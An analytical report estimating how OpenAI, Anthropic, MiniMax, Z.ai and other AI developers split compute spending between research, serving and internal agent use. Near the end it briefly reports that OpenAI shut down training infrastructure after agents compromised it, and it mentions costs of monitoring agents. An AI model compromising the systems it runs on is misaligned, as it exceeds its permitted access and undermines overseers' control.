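Microsoft's payments in the November leak, described as 20% of OpenAI's revenue, imply revenue of only $4.3 billion for the first nine months of 2025. OpenAI would have needed $8.7 billion in the last quarter to reach its audited total. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cites a likely reason from TechCrunch: the payments are net of money that Microsoft sends back for its own sales of OpenAI's models. The leak's inference figure could also be defined in a way that its label doesn't show.

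Research inference, Microsoft's own use and list prices could each explain some or all of the discrepancy, and the November documents could also contain an error. The *Financial Times* verified the audited accounts, whereas Zitron only discussed the Azure data with one of the newspaper's reporters before publishing. The accounts therefore deserve more weight where the two conflict.

### Was research's share half, or more?

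Epoch AI's January 2026 article on GPT-5's profitability assumed that about 40% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. In March, Epoch AI raised its estimate of inference costs after receiving new information, and removed free users' inference from its marketing estimate. The revised article puts 2025 spending at $8.8 billion for inference and $8.3 billion for R&D compute, making inference 51% of the total. It still divides staff pay using the 40% figure, apparently left over from the earlier version. By September, Epoch AI described the 2025 split as roughly even, with more going to R&D in 2024.

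The news outlet *The Information* reported that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025, and Epoch AI infers from this that serving free users cost about $4 billion. By these figures, research took about half of the compute, and paying and free users took about a quarter each.

OpenAI's margins depend on how the calculation treats free users. Fortune (2025) describes an internal "compute margin" that deducts only the cost of running models for paying users. If that cost was the reported $4.5 billion, the compute margin would be about 66% for 2025. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculates a gross margin of 43% from the audited accounts, up from 28% in 2024, but OpenAI told investors that its margin fell from 40% to 33%. These two measures moved in opposite directions, so they must include different costs. The 43% and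 33% margins imply 2025 costs that differ by $1.3 billion, so an analyst who estimates inference spending from a margin can easily be off by a billion dollars.

Epoch AI's figure for R&D compute is lower than Microsoft's R&D charge alone, which is a more serious problem for the even split. Microsoft credits may explain the gap. According to The Decoder, TechCrunch reported that these credits covered much of OpenAI's training, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. If the figures reported in the press counted only cash, they would understate research compute.

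The accounts support a range of 55% to 74% for research's share of compute spending. The share is 55% if research used only the $10.59 billion of compute from Microsoft and serving cost the full $8.8 billion implied by the investor margin. It is 74% if R&D compute cost $13.7 billion, which is R&D expense minus the lower pay estimate and purchased data, and serving cost $4.9 billion, which is cost of revenue without the revenue share. The true figure is more likely to be inside this range than at either end.

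### The 2026 budget and plans to 2030

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). The 2026 budget is roughly three times what OpenAI spent in 2025.

Brockman didn't split his figure between research and serving users, but other projections allow a rough estimate. Claw Times, a weak source that relies on another outlet's account of documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal*, puts research compute in 2026 at roughly $30 billion. Sacra's *OpenAI* gives projected inference costs of $14.1 billion. Research would take 68% of the combined $44.1 billion. OpenAI may have added the remaining $6 billion of the budget since making those projections, or it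 may be spending that neither covers.

The inference projection of $14.1 billion now looks low. OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and a gross margin of 39% in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. It has since projected revenue of $36 billion for the year. At a 39% margin, the cost of that revenue would be about $22 billion, or 44% of the compute budget if nearly all of the cost is compute. OpenAI would need a margin of 61% to keep the cost at $14.1 billion. Serving could therefore take 28% to 44% of the 2026 budget.

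OpenAI's longer-term projections also allocate most compute spending to research. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 OpenAI expected to spend about $665 billion on compute through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. That is 66%, close to the split in Microsoft's 2025 charges, though "training" may not cover everything in the R&D line. According to Digital Today, the documents seen by *The Wall Street Journal* included $121 billion for research computing in 2028 alone. Muppidi reported an earlier projection of about $235 billion for training and running models over several years through 2028 in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*.

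In February, OpenAI gave investors a public spending target of about $600 billion, and a July presentation gives $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the February figure was for compute and the July figure for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the increase may be a change of definition. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reports projected revenue of $840 billion for the same five years, slightly less than the planned spending. Neither article divides the $856 billion between research and serving users.

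Forecasts of the split are also less reliable than forecasts of the total, because OpenAI can plan its research but cannot fully control demand. In the summer of 2025, it forecast $6.6 billion of inference costs for the year, but it later told investors that the actual figure was 27% higher.

### OpenAI's statements on sharing its chips

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company trains frontier models on "premium hardware" and serves high-volume workloads on cheaper infrastructure. OpenAI hasn't said how much of its hardware goes to each. If research chips cost more per unit of capacity, research's share of spending is larger than its share of capacity. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Friar didn't name the cheaper chips and that they could be the same top-end processors, which are often the most cost-efficient.

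In 2025 the price difference may have reversed, which would make serving's share of spending larger than its share of the chips. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, demand for ChatGPT and the company's developer services exceeded expectations, and OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice.

Under pressure in late 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, which Fortune describes as shifting resources to the product. Resources can mean staff as well as chips, so this is only weak evidence about compute.

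Brockman discussed both uses in a September 2026 interview, which 卜 summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. He described ChatGPT's billion users as an "investment" that would gain value as models improved. He also said that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if these were all GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The company can evidently run its largest training job and still have most of its chips available for other work.

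By November 2026, Brockman had taken broader responsibility for compute, sales and products including ChatGPT and Codex, according to Sacra. The same executive therefore oversees both the supply of chips and the products that compete with research for them.

Some future capacity will be harder to move between uses. Sacra reports that OpenAI plans to make significant use of Jalapeño, its first chip designed for inference, from 2027. Such chips could still produce rollouts and synthetic data, but they would be poorly suited to pre-training. The Microsoft bill will also become a worse proxy as OpenAI spreads its work across more suppliers. OpenAI has committed about $690 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, including $250 billion to Microsoft.

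The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* reports that OpenAI had not published audited accounts and declined to comment on the leaked ones. The company filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year. A public filing would have to include audited accounts, but these might give only a total for compute, as Anthropic's filing does.

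## How do Anthropic and other developers divide theirs?

Anthropic probably spent about 60% of its compute budget on research in 2025 and 40% on serving users. The total compute expense it has published for 2026 is consistent with a research share anywhere from just under half to almost three-quarters. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have published figures for both uses and spent far more on research than on serving users. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division have, but not how those developers divide them.

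### Anthropic in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic had so little revenue in 2024 that research must have taken most of its compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) puts that revenue at $386 million, while the company reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute. If Anthropic had sold access to its models at cost, serving them would have taken 15% of the compute. If serving had cost twice as much as it brought in, the share would have been 31%.

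For 2025, Epoch AI uses figures that *The Information* reported that December. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion at a gross margin of 40%, which leaves $2.7 billion for inference. It also spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. On these figures, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to R&D and 40% to inference.

The two amounts add up to $6.8 billion, which matches what Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. That isn't an independent check if the same reporters calculated one of the numbers from the others. The company's share-offering documents provide a better check. They put compute and infrastructure expense at $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes, and at $4.4 billion for the first nine months, according to Sacra. The third quarter therefore cost about $2.0 billion, and the first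 quarter of 2026 cost about $3.4 billion. If spending grew by the same percentage in each of the two quarters after the third quarter of 2025, the fourth quarter cost $2.6 billion and the year cost about $7.0 billion, so the leaked total was about right.

It also supports Epoch AI's reading of "training" as including experiments. If the $4.1 billion covered only training runs, Anthropic would have had to pay for experiments separately, and little of the total is left for that.

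The margin is less certain. Anthropic pays its cloud partners a share of the revenue when they sell access to its model Claude, and Epoch AI cites a report that these payments totaled $360 million in 2025. If the 40% margin was calculated after deducting them, inference cost only $2.3 billion and research's share was 64%. If the margin excluded the cost of serving free users, research's share was lower than 60%. The figures were also "optimistic" projections that Anthropic made shortly before the year ended, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate somewhat speculative.

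Anthropic may not have been able to move all of its serving compute to research. Epoch AI estimates that running Claude on the cloud partners' own services took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, or a quarter of its serving compute. Anthropic pays for the chips used by these services but may not control them. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue now comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This part of its compute has therefore probably grown.

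### What Anthropic disclosed for 2026

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Compute is the company's largest operating expense, as Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports. The totals for 2026 are:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
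|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

The expense covers both research and serving, and analysts who have read the filing cite no breakdown of it by use. Strauss and O'Reilly list other useful figures that are missing: the number of tokens processed for customers, the cost per token, and how much of the contracted capacity Anthropic has received or is using.

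An analyst who estimates research compute by subtracting serving from the total counts idle chips as research. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that starts paying for an aircraft on delivery, whether or not the seats are full. Some of the 2026 expense may therefore have been for idle chips.

Outsiders can't work out the split from the hardware either. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to four types of chip across several clouds.

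### How much of it can serving have cost?

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 58% in the third. Inference cannot have cost more than that, so Anthropic kept at least 52% of its revenue after paying for inference compute in the second quarter and at least 42% in the third. This assumes the expense covers all the inference behind the revenue, including the chips that cloud partners use to run Claude.

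Finding the split requires an assumption about the actual margin after inference compute, $m$:

$$\text{serving's share of compute} = \frac{\text{revenue} \times (1 - m)}{\text{compute and infrastructure expense}}$$

| Assumed margin | Serving's share, second quarter | Serving's share, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 69% |
| 70% | 62% | 52% |
| 80% | 42% | 34% |
| 85% | 31% | 26% |

The result is very sensitive to the margin. Moving it from 70% to 85% halves the cost of serving, and so halves serving's share.

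The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year, according to the economist Brad DeLong's comments on Brookhart, Huang and Patel's *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (2026). By his account, newer chips produce 17 to 30 times as many tokens per second as an H100 but cost only about 70% more to own and run. Agents also reread much of the same text, which Anthropic can store instead of processing again, and customers have moved to more expensive models.

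SemiAnalysis predicted that Anthropic would make a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion, but Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million. That loss included a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the charge, the company would have made about $1.4 billion, so the forecast was reasonable about the underlying business, though this doesn't show that its figure for the margin on inference was right.

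Before the filing, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, below the 52% bound. That margin implies a cost of revenue of about $6.5 billion, $0.9 billion more than Anthropic's entire compute expense. Even if Anthropic had done no research, that $0.9 billion would have to come from costs other than compute. Gross margin may deduct such costs, including the cloud partners' share of revenue, but PitchBook's estimate was probably too low.

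#### Was the margin 85%?

Other evidence suggests a much higher margin. Herrera and Kahn reported a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, which gives a gross margin of 85% on revenue of $16.3 billion. The title of Palazzolo's article on the filing, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, has the same figure. If cost of revenue consisted entirely of compute and included all serving, serving took 27% of compute in that half and research took 73%.

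However, the $2.4 billion probably excludes some costs of selling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic gives its cloud partners 20% to 40% of the revenue from sales made through them. If such sales made up 40% of revenue in the first half of 2026, these payments came to between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion. Including them in the $2.4 billion would leave too little for inference, so Anthropic probably records them elsewhere. It may also record inference for free users elsewhere, in which case serving took more than 27% of compute.

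The 85% margin probably describes what Anthropic books as cost of revenue better than SemiAnalysis's model does. The 70% margin may be closer to the full cost of serving, since it allows for inference costs that Anthropic books elsewhere. These margins imply that serving took between 27% and 53% of compute over the first nine months of 2026.

#### The jump in the third quarter

Compute expense rose by $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. If the margin was 70% in both quarters, research compute rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion; if it was 85%, research compute rose from $3.8 billion to $7.3 billion.

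Part of this increase would come from higher prices, since the third-quarter expense included $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute. Research capacity may therefore have grown less than research spending.

Alternatively, the margin may have fallen. If research spending had stayed at $2.1 billion, serving would have cost $7.8 billion, or 79% of compute, and the margin would have dropped to 54%. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Sacra. Those cuts alone would only have reduced a 70% margin to 69%. The margin would have fallen further only if the cost of serving had also risen, for instance because Anthropic used the expensive short-term chips for it.

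DeLong wrote in July that Facebook, Google and SpaceX's AI division were renting chips to Anthropic for inference, but he gave no source. If Anthropic used all of its short-term compute for serving in the third quarter, serving made up at least 51% of compute and the margin was at most 71%. If the margin was instead 85%, serving cost only $2.5 billion, and at least half of the short-term compute went to research or stood idle.

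Later filings may not be directly comparable with these. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services, which it recorded as an expense when the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it increasingly leases equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accounts for the equipment more like an investment, spreading the cost over time. Revenue per dollar of compute could therefore change even if Anthropic used its chips in the same way.

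### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai are the only developers discussed here whose official documents separate research compute from inference. Both sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts first. Epoch AI sorted their expenses as follows:

| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
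| R&D compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |

Research took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's. Both companies spent several times their revenue on research compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent slightly less than its revenue on R&D compute.

The two companies spent little on inference partly because their businesses were small. A developer has to do a certain amount of research to train a competitive model, but it pays for inference only when people use the model. With ten times as many customers, the same research budget and the same cost per customer, MiniMax would have spent about $380 million on serving, and research's share would have fallen to 27%.

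Both companies also publish the parameters of many of their models, so other firms can download and run them. The developers' accounts do not include that inference, so a small serving budget is a poor indicator of how much a model is used worldwide.

Z.ai's figures are also incomplete, because its R&D compute leaves out equipment the company owns. Adding the cost of owned research equipment would raise research's share above 95%, while adding owned serving equipment would lower it. Research would almost certainly still exceed serving, because the gap between them is so large.

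These are the best-documented splits of any developer, but they are a poor guide to how larger developers divide their compute. Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025 was about 22 times MiniMax's and 11 times Z.ai's at an annual rate, and Anthropic had far more revenue relative to its research spending.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division

For these three developers, even the number of chips is hard to pin down, because their parent companies also use chips for other businesses.

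Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running DeepMind's Gemini models for companies. The other half includes DeepMind's research and largely unrelated systems, such as content recommendation. DeepMind therefore uses more than half of Google's compute only if running Gemini for cloud customers uses more compute than those unrelated systems. Epoch AI guesses that it uses less, which puts DeepMind's share a little below half.

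Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's share, 32% to 67%, corresponds to between 1.3 million and 2.7 million H100-equivalents. That range is too wide to establish a firm split. Nobody outside Google knows exactly how much compute DeepMind uses for research, but even if the figure were known to be 1 million H100-equivalents, research could still account for anywhere from 37% to 78% of DeepMind's compute.

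Serving is also hard to define at Google. Sacra notes that the company can build Gemini into Search, Workspace and Android, and more than a billion people use the separate Gemini app each month. An analyst has to decide whether to count a Gemini answer in a search result as DeepMind's serving or as a cost of running Search.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips that it had not yet installed. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 it used about half of its compute for frontier AI and half for recommending posts and advertisements. If the same split applied at the end of the year, Meta Superintelligence Labs' share would be roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks the lab's share has probably risen since those estimates, because Meta prioritized frontier AI in late 2025. Meta has also started renting chips from Google, Oracle and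 CoreWeave, which the 2.3 million figure excludes.

It isn't always clear whether Meta's work is for language models or for recommending posts. The systems that choose posts for Instagram are also large transformers, the type of network behind language models, so the same research could improve both.

SpaceX's AI division, formerly the independent company xAI, has a smaller and better-known fleet. Epoch AI estimates that it had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 550,000 of them at the Colossus 1 and 2 sites in Memphis, Tennessee. There is no comparable evidence on how it divided them between training its Grok models and serving users.

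In 2026 the division agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor. Forlini puts Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Colossus 1 made up nearly half of the division's compute at the end of 2025, but the division plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. An estimate based on the chips SpaceX owns would now attribute many of Anthropic's training runs and customers to SpaceX.

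Epoch AI describes its estimates for DeepMind and Meta as especially uncertain. But the estimates are useful for comparing the size of developers, and they suggest that DeepMind may not have more compute than OpenAI, despite Google's large lead in chips.

### Is two thirds of AI compute used for inference?

Articles about AI often give a much higher share for inference than the figures for individual developers suggest. *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, for example, puts it at roughly two thirds of all AI compute, up from one third in 2023. That figure covers every AI chip in the world, and frontier developers use only some of them.

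Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is probably still below half if DeepMind and Meta's lab are included. The rest belongs to users such as smaller developers, companies running downloadable models, and internet companies that recommend content. Many of these train few or no large models, so most of their compute can go to inference.

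Anthropic's 2025 accounts show why the industry figure doesn't fit a frontier developer. If inference had taken two thirds of the company's $6.8 billion compute bill, it would have cost $4.5 billion, equal to its entire revenue for the year. That would have left a margin of about zero after inference, but the company reported 40%.

The industry and developer figures can both be right. Suppose the five largest developers use 45% of the world's AI compute and devote 40% of it to serving. Inference would then reach two thirds of compute worldwide only if everyone else used 88% of theirs for it. That is high, but the industry figure may also include inference that developers run for research, such as rollouts and synthetic data generation. If a third of the five developers' research compute is such inference, inference makes up 60% of their compute, and everyone else would need to use only 72%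 of theirs for it.

Activant Capital also notes that more than half of CoreWeave's fleet is used for inference rather than training, but CoreWeave's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of that inference may be for research.

### The developers compared

The percentages below are shares of spending on compute.

| Developer | Period | Research | Serving | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
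| OpenAI | 2025 | 55–74% | 26–45% | Medium: leaked audited accounts, in conflict with other leaks |
| Anthropic | 2024 | About 70% or more | About 30% or less | Low: revenue from the filing, reported cloud spending and an assumed limit on losses |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | About 40% | Medium: press reports from December 2025; the filing supports the total but not the split |
| Anthropic | January–September 2026 | 47–73% | 27–53% | Medium: official total, with an assumed margin of 70–85% |
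| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 79% | 21% | High: prospectus |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | 95% | 5% | High: prospectus, though it leaves out owned research equipment |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Only a chip estimate: 1.3–2.7 million H100-equivalents |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | End of 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Only a chip estimate: very roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents |
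| SpaceX's AI division | End of 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Only a chip estimate: 0.6–0.7 million H100-equivalents |

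## How much research compute goes into released models?

At the three developers with estimates, final training runs accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending. Most of the rest probably went to experiments, trial runs and unreleased models, though none of the three publishes a breakdown. Internal inference is also growing quickly, as researchers hand more of their work to AI agents.

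### The share at three companies

Denain and Wu estimated what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai paid for the final training runs of their released models, using the cost formula described earlier. They then divided the result by each company's R&D compute spending:

| Company | Spending period | Models released | R&D compute | Final runs' share | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
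| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, Denain and Wu counted the base model's training once. They left out models that a company sold only privately. They think this makes little difference, because those models were probably versions of released models with a little extra training.

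These shares are rough estimates. Rental prices and utilisation alone make the cost of a set of final runs uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so Z.ai's share could easily be 7% or 21%. Final runs would have taken half of R&D compute only if they had cost five times the estimate at OpenAI, four times at Z.ai and a little over twice at MiniMax. The finding that they took a minority is therefore fairly safe for OpenAI and Z.ai, but less so for MiniMax.

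OpenAI's share depends heavily on GPT-4.5, which, at its midpoint estimate of $392 million, accounts for about 80% of the company's spending on final runs. If OpenAI had decided not to release the model, the share would have fallen to about 2%, although the company would have used its chips in the same way. The share depends less on the estimate of total R&D compute. Different guesses about how OpenAI amortised its research compute would put that total at $4 billion or $6 billion, and the share at 12% or 8%.

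MiniMax's share depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute the company has not disclosed. Denain and Wu put its cost at $18 million (90% interval, $5 million to $51 million). They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2% (90% interval, 6.4% to 23.5%). The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps its experiments in the R&D total. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, the share for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

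The MiniMax figures also contain two discrepancies. Denain and Wu describe Hailuo 02 as about 40% of the company's final training compute, but its $18 million is more than half of the $32 million implied by their headline share. Their $141 million covers four quarters, but Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's costs gives $142 million for the last three alone. If the breakdown is right, MiniMax spent more over the full period and 22.6% is too high. Z.ai's share is probably too high as well, because its R&D figure leaves out equipment that the company owns.

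No comparable estimate exists for Anthropic, but it now spends more on research than OpenAI did in 2024. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) attributes less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 to serving customers. This supports the upper part of the range given earlier for research and leaves at least $6 billion for R&D. If final training runs took the same share of R&D compute as at the other three companies, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion.

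### What is the rest of the compute for?

Much research compute probably goes to scaling experiments. For each change they are seriously considering, researchers train a series of models with, say, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the final run's compute. They plot each model's error against its compute and extend the curve to the compute planned for the final run.

A single small test isn't enough to judge an idea, because the idea's value can change with scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

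Before committing thousands of chips for months, a developer also does trial runs, which Epoch AI says are often called "derisking runs". These use the planned design and software at a smaller size or for a shorter time, to find bugs and instabilities while they are still easy to fix. Developers also never release some full-size models because they perform worse than hoped.

An invented project shows how these uses can add up to much more than the final run:

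| Work | Number of runs | Compute per run, relative to the final run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Larger scaling experiments | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Derisking runs | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Unreleased full-size model | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Final run | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The final run uses a sixth of the FLOP. If it achieves 25% utilisation and everything else achieves 10%, it accounts for 7% of the spending, slightly less than OpenAI's estimated share. Running many small jobs could therefore make the company's share this low, even without a major failure.

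Large developers have enough chips to do many large training runs in parallel. According to Epoch AI, a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, perhaps half of them for research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some direct evidence of how research chips are divided among models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the model it released that September, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of these GPUs before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards.

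Most of this compute was therefore going to other models less than a month before OpenAI announced Astra. But the period was unusual. OpenAI had shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July after finding that agents had compromised it, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Until 6 August, most Astra-class experiments were tests of new safety and security measures.

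Evaluation, synthetic data and monitoring also take up part of the research budget. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. The overhead varies a lot by workload, but it means that supervision takes more compute as agents are used more.

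### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu used the three shares to test the common idea that AI companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments than the leader and spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. A company at the frontier has to try many research directions to find out what works at scale. A follower can read the leader's papers, hear rumours, study the leader's models or train on their outputs. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible.

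MiniMax seems to fit, with more than twice OpenAI's share. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, which is evidence that it also learned from a leader. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. It may have learned from Claude too, since the testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because GLM-5 could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

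Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share is 12.2%, almost identical to Z.ai's, so the apparent pattern may come from this one video model, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Adjusting for Hailuo's experiments restores part of the difference, but the adjustment relies on a guess about how MiniMax divided its research. Estimates for only three companies, with errors this large, cannot confirm or refute the hypothesis, as Denain and Wu also conclude.

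The final run's share of R&D compute may also be the wrong measure of what followers save by copying. If a follower copies a more efficient training method, its final run and its experiments both become cheaper, so the ratio between them need not change. MiniMax spent about 1/35 as much as OpenAI on R&D compute, and Z.ai about 1/23 as much. These gaps are consistent with large savings from copying that the final run's share would not show, but they don't measure those savings, because neither company matched everything OpenAI was building.

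Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers much. Its article on whether developers with little compute can keep up notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs. It adds that large companies read the academic literature and can copy small ones, especially those that publish their models, and that researchers move in both directions. The article makes a good case that followers still need many experiments, but it doesn't show how many they would have needed without anyone to copy.

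### How much compute do AI agents use for research?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on internal inference. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000. The agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

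OpenAI reported that its research department's median use of Codex, the company's coding agent, was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in output tokens. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which median daily spending rose from about $150 in June to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff gained access to Astra in late July.

These figures suggest that researchers' agents still use only a small part of OpenAI's compute. If half of the researchers used at least $600 a day and a tenth used at least $7,000, average use was at least $940. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its research organisation, but with 2,000 members and 250 working days, the total would be at least $470 million a year. That is about 1% of the $50 billion the company expected to spend on compute in 2026. The heaviest users could push the average much higher. But OpenAI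 values the tokens at the prices outside developers pay. Its actual cost is presumably lower, though Mink notes that the company does not disclose it.

The 1% share may soon grow. Two more increases by the same factor as the one between June and August would raise it to about 15% of the same budget. Agents also create demand for other research compute. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although OpenAI says its available compute had also grown significantly.

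#### A rising share as a sign of automation

Internal inference should grow faster than deployment inference if agents take over more of the research. But this signal could be misleading in either direction. An efficiency breakthrough would let agents do more work with less compute, and investors could push developers to shift chips to serving customers even as research became more automated.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking compute as a percentage of all R&D spending, which should rise as spending shifts from salaries to chips. The earlier estimates put OpenAI's share at about 64% in 2024 and between 55% and 71% in 2025, a range too wide to show whether it changed. Even a clear rise could be due only to bigger training runs or more expensive chips.

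A low share of internal inference doesn't rule out extensive automation, because research agents can be cheap to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, and they closed 97% of the performance gap that defined the task. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

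Running time is also a poor measure of how much useful research the agents produce. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. *When AI builds itself* describes a similar progression at Anthropic, from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write whole files. But Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's report doesn't separate the gains due to automation from those due to more compute, more data and human-led research. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

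Developers intend to automate more of their AI research. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves its successors. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this kind of automation because AI capabilities could advance much faster than methods for keeping AI aligned with human intentions. If that happened, compute logs might show some of the earlier signs.

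### Why do laws count only a model's training compute?

Some governments use training compute to decide which models or companies to regulate. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* gives two American examples. A Biden administration executive order, later rescinded, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. California's AI safety law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold to identify the companies that must meet its transparency requirements.

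As Denain and Wu note, people who discuss such thresholds often mean only the final training run. This leaves out most of the compute behind the model. Suppose a developer's final run uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just under the American threshold. If final runs take 10% of its R&D compute spending and run at 25% utilisation, while the rest of its R&D runs at 10%, the developer has used about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total.

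There are still good reasons to count only the run that produced the model:
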